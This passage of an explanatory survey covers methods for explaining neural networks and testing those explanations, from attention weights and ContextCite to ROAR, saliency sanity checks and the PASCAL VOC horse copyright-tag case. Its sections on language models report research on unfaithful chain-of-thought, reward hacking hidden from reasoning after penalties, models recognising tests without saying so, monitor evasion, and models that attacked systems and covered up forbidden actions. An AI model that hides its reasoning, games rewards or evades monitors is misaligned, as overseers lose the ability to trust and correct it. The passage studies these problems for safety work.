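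Newer designs do better on some tests. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concepts, which should leave a model that relies on their meaning doing no better than chance. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but an earlier label-free design, which doesn't need people to label the concepts, leaked strongly.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage should not be eliminated, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete and a model without leakage therefore has to be inaccurate. With only 22 concepts for the bird species, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time. This second model still responded properly to corrections because its training penalized errors made when all the named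 concepts had their true values. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models.

This is a good argument for allowing leakage when accuracy and corrections matter most. It is less convincing for detecting dataset bias, because a copyright tag could affect the output through the unnamed values while every named concept looked sensible. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a concern, but treats them as a general problem with neural networks.

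### Large models

Label-free designs still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, according to Espinosa Zarlenga. The gap is wider for language models. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, (2026) prefer interpretable models where feasible. But they write that language models and other large general-purpose models have no known interpretable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

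Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, argue that computer vision research should spend less effort on new explanation methods and more on comparing how understandable models are. Existing tools can compare what different models represent, but it is harder to establish whether independent evaluators can understand a model. Colin and colleagues insist that researchers must measure this instead of inferring it. A doctor who can follow a model with three rules may not be able to follow one with 4,456 curves, so models designed to be readable should face the same test.

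## Explaining the outputs of language models

A classifier returns one score for each class, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time. At every step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so an explanation has to specify which part of the answer it accounts for. That could be a single token, a statement or the whole reply. The usual score for a piece of text Y that follows a prompt X is its log-probability, which adds up over the tokens:

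log P(Y | X) = Σ_t log P(y_t | X, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Suppose a model reads a company report and writes "Profits fell 12%", assigning the three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of the whole statement is their product, 0.36. Removing the sentence that contains the figure from the report might lower the probability of "12%" to 0.04 and leave the other two unchanged, which would reduce the probability of the statement to 0.018. An explanation of "fell" alone would not show that the statement depends on that sentence.

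Researchers can also choose which input features to score. A heatmap over every token of a 50-page document is hard to read, so many methods score sentences or whole documents instead. The words the model has already generated are inputs too. If the model refers to "this 12% fall" late in a reply, it may be copying the figure from earlier in that reply, and an explanation limited to the prompt would miss this.

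Most methods keep the reply fixed and measure how its probability changes. This takes little compute, because the model can score an existing text in one run. But a drop in the probability of the exact wording doesn't prove that the model would stop making the claim, since it may write "Earnings were down by 12%" instead of "Profits fell 12%".

### The dispute over attention weights

Relevance propagation can attribute a share of the output to each token, but it needs special rules for transformers. Attention weights look like a ready-made attribution because the model already produces one for every token.

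In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's output. They used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer to combine the results. The attention weights usually correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. For each text, they also searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged, and they often found them. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights did not, yet the prediction was the same.

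Different attention weights can produce the same attention output. If two tokens both have the value v, their weighted average is a·v + (1 − a)·v = v for any weight a. Recurrent networks mix information between neighbouring words before the attention layer, so many of the values may be similar.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen their alternative attention weights separately for each text, so no model had learned to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original outputs while attending to different words. They then passed the attention weights of both the original and imitating models to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On most datasets, this network performed better with the original weights, which suggests that those weights contained information about which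 words were useful. On some other datasets, though, a model with equal weights for all words did about as well as one with learned attention, so the learned weights could explain very little.

The two results are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that many sets of attention weights can produce the same output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the learned weights are not arbitrary. Neither result justifies inferring from a high weight that a word changed the output. This inference is even harder in transformers because every layer has many attention heads (separate attention calculations), and a token's values in later layers can contain information from any earlier token. A weight also doesn't reflect the size of the value it multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.5 contributed by a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5.

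Researchers now mostly treat attention weights as evidence to check against removals.

### Tracing a statement to its sources in the prompt

*ContextCite* (2024) applies the idea behind LIME to documents in a prompt. It finds the sources of a statement in five steps:

1. Split the context into d sources, such as sentences.
2. Draw n random subsets of the sources. Each vector v_i records which sources stay (1) and which go (0).
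3. Run the model on each reduced context and record the probability p_i that it would write the same statement.
4. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)), because a weighted sum could otherwise predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.
5. Fit a weighted sum by minimising Σ_i (ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) − b − Σ_j w_j v_ij)² + λ Σ_j |w_j|.

The weight w_j is the attribution of source j. Unlike LIME, the method has no closeness weights, so the user doesn't have to choose σ. The penalty λ sets most of the weights to zero, which suits statements that draw on only a few sources.

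This sparsity also reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, *ContextCite* used 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but sparse regression can if only a handful of the weights differ from zero. The number of runs it needs grows roughly with the number of relevant sources multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of sources. A statement that sums up the tone of a whole document depends on many sources, so 32 runs may be too few.

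Removing one sentence at a time would take 98 runs and could still miss the source. Suppose the profit figure appears in two sentences, and the model writes "12%" with a probability of 0.9 if the context contains at least one of them and 0.1 if it contains neither. Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so both score 0, just as occlusion fails on the tagged horse picture. The log-odds are 2.2 for each of the three contexts with at least one of the sentences and −2.2 for the context with neither, so the fitted sum gives each sentence a weight of 2.2 before the penalty shrinks the weights.

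This matters when comparing faster methods. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing one source at a time, and is more than 300 times as fast as measuring it directly. It reuses stored computations for the unchanged start of the prompt, tests large sections before the sentences inside them, and uses a small model in place of a large one. Making that model smaller, or having it discard more of the sources in advance, saves time but makes the results less accurate. *AttriBoT* describes ContextCite as an approximation of the same one-at-a-time effects, but the two quantities can differ. In the example of the repeated profit figure, a method can match the one-at-a-time effects perfectly and still give no credit to either sentence.

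*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) returns to attention weights and uses removals to learn which of them to trust. Averaging the weights over all heads is unreliable, so the method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ_h for each head h. The attribution of a source is then

w_j = Σ_h θ_h · A_h(j)

where A_h(j) is the attention that head h pays to source j while the model writes the statement. Learning the coefficients takes many removals, but only once for each model. After that, AT2 needs no further removals, and its attributions are about as good as those of methods that make many for every statement. The measure is how well the fitted sum predicts the effects of new random removals. So attention weights can support a good attribution, although the raw weights alone are a poor one.

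Even a perfect attribution of this kind doesn't verify the model's statement. If the report had said that profits rose 12% and the model had written "Profits fell 12%", the report's sentence would still get a high weight for the figure. Running the model with every source removed is also useful. If the statement stays likely, the model probably learned it in training, and training-data attribution is the better tool.

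### Written reasoning and what it leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought looks like an explanation that anyone can read. It is faithful if it includes the factors that actually determined the answer. Researchers can test this by adding such a factor themselves and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

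In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models' explanations mention biases introduced through the prompt. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A), and the models followed this spurious correlation. This and similar biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. Only 1 of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

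In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

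Some switches to the hinted answer happen by chance, so the researchers corrected for them. Suppose a question has n options, and let p be the rate of switching to the hinted answer and q the rate of switching to some other new answer. Chance accounts for about q/((n − 2)p) of the switches to the hinted answer. With four options, p = 20% and q = 4%, chance accounts for about 10% of them. If the hint is acknowledged in the reasoning for 27% of all switches to the hinted answer, the corrected rate is 27%/0.9 = 30%.

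With more training on right answers, the rate rose to 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one, then levelled off.

These experiments may understate how useful written reasoning is for spotting misbehaviour, because following a hint takes no reasoning and the model doesn't need to write about it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model has to write down the steps of a task it can't solve otherwise. This argument is strong, but it gets weaker as models solve more problems without writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

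Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run that applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while the signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

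If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, the figures work out as follows for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On that assumption, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was not part of any production model, but the result agrees with an earlier OpenAI experiment in which penalising openly stated plans to cheat led a model to cheat without stating them (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of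 Promoting Obfuscation*).

Models differ in how well they can control their written reasoning when asked to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

### Circuit tracing

Since a model's written reasoning can omit factors that influenced its output, some researchers examine its activations instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced a method that breaks the activations into features much like those of a sparse autoencoder, then graphs how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

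For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model used that intermediate step. The method also showed that the model's explanation of its own arithmetic was unfaithful. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

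The graphs take the attention weights as given, so they don't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. The researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and reading a single graph can take hours.

### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools turn activations directly into words. The Jacobian lens does this with a linear calculation. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here measure how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's later computation. Averaging these tables over many tokens gives one fixed table per layer, which converts the activations into the concepts they represent. For the Dallas prompt, a good lens should show "Texas" at a middle layer.

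Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens have very noisy slopes that spoil the average. Their improved version of the lens groups similar activations, computes a table for each group and learns to discard the groups that give poor results. It also uses relevance propagation for the backward pass. It identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, but they present this result as preliminary.

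Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, begin with two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation a into a text. The second, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction â close to the original, so that

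‖a − â‖²

is small. A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the readable output as the main advantage over sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, whose results are hard to interpret.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. If the verbaliser wrote "cow" for every horse and the reconstructor learned to turn "cow" back into the activation for a horse, the error would be zero. Both start as copies of a model that already uses words in their normal sense, which makes such a code less likely but doesn't rule it out.

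Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways. They tested whether the descriptions revealed facts that could be inferred from the context, such as a user's occupation, and found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They confirmed individual findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompt. They also had AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour.

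Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although its written output didn't mention this. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, such descriptions appeared for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. This is a problem for evaluators because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

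*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* also warns that descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer, so even a theme that recurs in many of them needs independent confirmation. It adds that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would make them less useful for audits. A penalty on written reasoning had the same kind of effect in Google's training run, which supports this warning.

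### A change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less as they improve. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, when it stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems where it could measure progress.

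The Anthropic team is also working on monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations. These can help catch problems that a reader of the model's outputs would miss, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

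## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Nobody has a true explanation of a network's decision to compare a heatmap with. Samek and colleagues point out that an expert could write one only by already understanding how the network decides. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by removing the features that an explanation ranks highest, scrambling the model's weights, or building data for which they think they know the correct explanation.

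### Maps drawn by people and judgement by eye

Das and Rad describe a benchmark in which ten people marked the parts of ImageNet pictures that mattered to them. The benchmark combined their marks into one weighted map and compared it with LIME's explanation. LIME did poorly because it highlighted parts that people had not marked.

That measures plausibility, though, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful. A faithful heatmap of the horse-and-tag model would lose points for highlighting the tag, just as faithful maps lose points in the localisation task when a network relies on the background. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of evaluation metrics, warn that maps that always highlight the centre of the picture can also score well on such benchmarks.

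Judging heatmaps by eye has the same problem. Das and Rad applied eight methods to Inception v3's classifications of four photographs: saliency maps, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, its relative DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. The network correctly classified a koala and a leaf beetle with about 95% confidence and a sandbar with 38%, and misclassified a horse as an Arabian camel with 17%.

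On the sandbar photograph, Integrated Gradients highlighted the sand, some plastic chairs and a little of the sky. Grad-CAM highlighted the chairs and the sand, LIME mainly the chairs and the sky, and SHAP the sand and the sky. Das and Rad judged Integrated Gradients better than the older gradient methods, partly because people expect a sandbar to come with a beach and a blue sky. But all four maps are plausible, and the comparison does not show whether the network used the chairs. Das and Rad call the lack of a quantitative measure of correctness a major flaw of such maps.

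An odd-looking heatmap is just as hard to interpret. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that either the model or the explanation may be at fault, and the heatmap alone doesn't show which.

### Pixel-flipping

Pixel-flipping tests a ranking of pixels on the model itself:

1. Sort the pixels from most to least relevant according to the explanation.
2. Remove the most relevant remaining pixel and record the class score.
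3. Repeat until no pixels are left, and plot the scores as a curve.

The faster the curve falls, the more faithful the explanation is supposed to be. Samek and colleagues ran this test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, filling in the removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visual artefacts. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and LRP all did much better than removing pixels in random order. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which they attribute to VGG-16's more explicit layer structure.

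Integrated Gradients lowered the score fastest at first, but its curve levelled off. In a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, removing the top 10% of pixels destroyed most of the score while the dog still looked almost intact. The method had in effect built an adversarial example by finding pixels to which the network was very sensitive, but not the whole pattern that the network recognised. An explanation can therefore produce a steep curve while showing a person little about how the network treats ordinary pictures.

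Samek and colleagues also compared how fast each method ran and how readable its heatmaps were, using the size of the compressed image file as a proxy for readability.

| | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size, VGG-16 (bytes) | 698 | 5,795 | 1,828 |
| File size, ResNet-50 (bytes) | 694 | 5,978 | 2,928 |
| Explanations per second, VGG-16 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 204.1 |
| Explanations per second, ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 188.7 |

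File size is a crude measure of readability, since a blank heatmap would score best. The speeds are more useful. LRP was the fastest, which matters to anyone who wants to explain every picture in a dataset, but the speeds of the other two methods depend on their settings. Integrated Gradients used 25 gradient evaluations per picture here, and occlusion would run faster with fewer patch positions.

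A deeper weakness is that, for the horse-and-tag model, pixel-flipping can't distinguish an explanation that ranks the horse first from one that ranks the tag first. In a tagged horse picture, the scores are 1, 1 and 0 whichever is removed first. Pixel-flipping can detect an explanation that ranks an irrelevant patch of sky above either of them, because the score then stays at 1 for one step longer.

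### Removing features and retraining

As with occlusion, the unnatural look of the damaged pictures can lower the score by itself. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, not from missing information.

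Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), builds on this result:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures, and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

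An explanation scores better when accuracy drops more. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets of photographs, which took well over a thousand training runs. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single noisy estimate, but two related methods did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

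Retraining creates a new problem because the heatmap explains the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose a model reads only the copyright tag and is right on 98% of the 200 test pictures from the earlier example. A faithful heatmap marks the tag. Once the tags are gone, a new network can learn to recognise the horse instead and reach 100%. Because accuracy has risen, the faithful heatmap gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone, and they recommend looking for a sudden fall at some level of removal. This helps when the method ranks all the redundant features highly, but if the heatmap marks only the tag, the horse is not removed early enough to produce that fall.

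The test also favours blurry heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, a 2021 paper that used ROAR on small photographs, found that its own method scored slightly below Grad-CAM and drew level once its maps were smoothed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, explain why this is a problem. Let A be the heatmap, Ã the blurred heatmap, X the picture, and Z the model together with the explanation method. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the model:

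I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours improved it in 74. ROAD, a variant designed to remove some of ROAR's flaws, showed the same bias.

The shape of the removed area accounts for much of this. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs, without using a model to choose which pixels to remove. When they removed scattered random pixels, a retrained network classified 71% of the pictures correctly. When they removed one random rectangle of the same total size, accuracy fell to 28%, because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing head. A good ROAR score may therefore depend more on how smooth the heatmap is than on the model.

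### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ask for less. They don't try to measure how faithful an explanation is, only whether it depends on what the model has learned. Their first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. (Das and Rad's survey misdescribes the second test as a comparison between an input and altered versions of it.)

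Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed substantially when the model's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed even when every layer was random, so these methods can't show what a particular model learned.

As soon as the top layers were randomized, the signed attributions from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input lost all correlation with the originals. But the maps still looked much the same, and a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply something like a gradient by the pixel values, so the input image stays visible even if the gradient is noise. The effect was particularly strong on handwritten digits, where the background pixels are zero.

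Adebayo and colleagues compare such heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no model or training. The output looks strikingly like some heatmaps. They also show how an untrained convolutional layer can produce this effect. In a uniform region of the image, the same neurons are active at every position, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, a different set of neurons is active and the gradient changes, so the outline appears in the heatmap.

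*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later questioned what a failure means, showing that the results depend on the data. If a picture contains only one object, a trained and an untrained network may both produce a map of that object. Its test therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed, so this test gives no reason to prefer either.

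Passing the original tests is weak evidence that an explanation matches the model. Plain gradients pass them, yet assign a score of 0 to both the horse and the tag in a tagged picture of a horse.

### Data and models with known answers

Researchers can also test explanations on data designed so that they know which features a model is likely to use. Das and Rad describe BAM, a dataset made by pasting objects into photographs of scenes. If the same object appears in the same place in every class of scene, a model should learn to ignore it, and an explanation that highlights it is probably wrong. Other researchers deliberately add a confounder to the data and check whether explanations reveal it.

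The weak point is the assumption that the model learned what its makers intended. A feature can deserve credit without having any relation to the label. Suppose the label is z, and a model sees two features:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η

where η is random noise. The second feature is independent of the label, but the best model is x₁ − x₂, which uses it to cancel the noise. If z = 1 and η = 3, the features are 4 and 3, and the output is 1. Erasing x₂ raises the output to 4. An explanation that gives x₂ a contribution of −3 is faithful to the model, but a benchmark that calls x₂ irrelevant would mark it as a mistake.

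Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has this problem. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and added a shared noise to all 16 that was about ten times as strong as the signal. They then ranked the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible explanation. Removing those features quickly reduced accuracy without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy stayed steady until all 12 were gone. They take this as proof that retraining evaluates the ranking correctly, which is true if the goal is to identify features that carry information about the label. But the original model probably used the other 12 to cancel noise, so the test without retraining was more relevant to explaining that model.

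One way around this is to explain a model whose computation is already known, as with the horse-and-tag model. Dembinsky and colleagues found 12 papers that propose such checks. But these models are much simpler than the networks people need to explain.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on XAI-Bench, a collection of synthetic datasets with known explanations. The strength of the correlation between features affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did. MAPLE, which fits local surrogates, beat the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. LIME's explanations worsened the most as the number of features grew. They also concluded that a robust comparison requires repeating the experiment with several random seeds.

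### Disagreement between methods and between models

Deng and colleagues show nine markedly different heatmaps of one bird photograph, each from a different method. They argue that if only one attribution can be faithful, some of these methods must be wrong. That condition is doubtful, because the methods don't all measure the same thing. In a tagged horse picture, occlusion gives the tag a score of 0, which is the correct effect of erasing it, while the tag's Shapley value of 0.5 is its share of the credit. A user who sees only a heatmap labelled "importance" can't tell which of these it shows.

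Explanations also change when developers retrain the same kind of model on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it always puts one feature above the other.

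To prove this, suppose two equally good credit models differ only in the random starting point of their training, and one relies more on income while the other relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A method can meet both demands only by leaving the two features unranked, which gives up completeness.

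Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which cut reversals to below 1%, and reporting a tie between features that the average can't separate. This is good advice for finding which features matter in the data, but it is less useful for checking one model that a bank already uses. That model may rely on income, and the average over 25 others would hide this.

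### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a different impossibility result, which concerns a single model. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes slightly from its current value. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether to raise or lower a figure on the form, and a doctor may want to know whether an X-ray model responds to a watermark. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two possible behaviours, such as "responds" and "does not respond".

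Two numbers describe how well any such decision rule works. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none, both for the least favourable model. For every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better. (Caraker and colleagues summarise this work as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is wrong, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.)

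If a model has one feature, with input x = 1 and baseline 0, any attribution method that satisfies completeness must assign that feature f(1) − f(0).

- The model min(1, 2x) rises from 0 to 1, so the attribution is 1. But the function is flat around x = 1, and a small change to the input does nothing.
- The model max(1 − 2x, 2x − 1) equals 1 at both ends, so the attribution is 0. But its slope at x = 1 is 2.

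The attribution depends on the function's behaviour all the way to the baseline, but the user asked only about its behaviour near the input. One can always give the attribution any desired value by changing the function farther away, while keeping its behaviour near the input the same.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. It also does not apply to the plain gradient if the user asks only about very small changes.

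The result describes the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is weaker evidence because the features were single pixels, whereas people read heatmaps by region.

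This is a strong argument against using a SHAP value to decide which way to move a feature, but it doesn't show that the attributions are false. They correctly divide the difference between the output and the baseline's output. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when a feature moves all the way to a single baseline value, though the attribution may mislead there too. For example, the 0.5 that Integrated Gradients assigns to the tag would mislead a user who wants to know what erasing the tag does.

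Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. If its slope never exceeds L, then n runs at random points within a distance δ of the present value never raise a false alarm, and they detect a change in output of at least ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a detection rate of 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten watermark pixels, a detection rate above 90% would take an estimated 20,000 runs.

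*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another limit, which applies to much simpler functions. Any explanation that adds up separate numbers for each feature fails if even a single group of features is correlated. Scoring whole groups of features avoids this problem. In the horse-and-tag model, the pair would get the full score of 1, and the user would at least see that it includes the tag.

### Forty-one kinds of metric

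Dembinsky and colleagues screened 1,459 papers and found 362 that proposed a way of evaluating explanations without human participants. They sorted these into 41 kinds of metric, 18 of which directly measure faithfulness. The most common kind, used in 119 papers, compares explanations with a known or human-drawn answer. Another 75 papers remove or add features in order of importance, as pixel-flipping does. Only ten papers retrain the model, five randomise its weights and two shuffle its labels.

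Few of the 41 tests have a threshold for separating good explanations from bad ones, and researchers have not agreed on which tests to use. Deng and colleagues add that different tests often lead to very different conclusions about the same methods. Researchers who introduce a new explanation method can therefore usually find a test on which it outperforms the others. Explanations can also be manipulated. For instance, small changes to an input can alter the heatmap without changing the prediction.

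Dembinsky and colleagues advise using several complementary metrics, prioritising faithfulness, and comparing every result with a random explanation. They also warn against grading a method on a quantity it was built to optimise. For example, a counterfactual search that minimises the distance from the original input will score well on distance.

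## Finding bias in a dataset from a model's explanations

The best-known case of explanations exposing a biased dataset concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two classifiers on its 20 classes. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that converts the local textures of a picture into a long list of statistics and takes a weighted sum of them. The network had the higher mean average precision, 72.1% against 60.0%. (Average precision measures how well the scores rank pictures with the object above pictures without it.) On horses, however, they scored almost the same, with 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

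Bach and his co-authors adapted relevance propagation to Fisher vectors and drew heatmaps for both models. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse. In one horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap put almost all the relevance in the bottom-left corner, where a careful look revealed a copyright tag. The classifier's average heatmap for the horse class highlighted the same corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that about a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and that the tagged pictures came from a single horse-themed website. According to Samek and colleagues, nobody noticed the tags for almost a decade.

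Editing the images confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmaps had suggested. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted a tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the classifier detected a horse.

Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag and the network did not. The classifier computes separate statistics for eight regions of each picture, so a mark that keeps appearing in the same corner gets its own inputs to the weighted sum. The network had already been trained on ImageNet pictures of many animals, including zebras and sorrel horses, so it had better features.

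Besides the tag, the classifier used water as a shortcut. It recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. To measure reliance on the background across a whole class, Bach and colleagues divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box around the object by the average inside it. For the Fisher vector classifier, boats and aeroplanes had particularly high ratios. This measure needs a dataset with the boxes already drawn, and a high ratio doesn't show whether the model relied on water, sky or a tag.

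### Suspecting, confirming and measuring a bias

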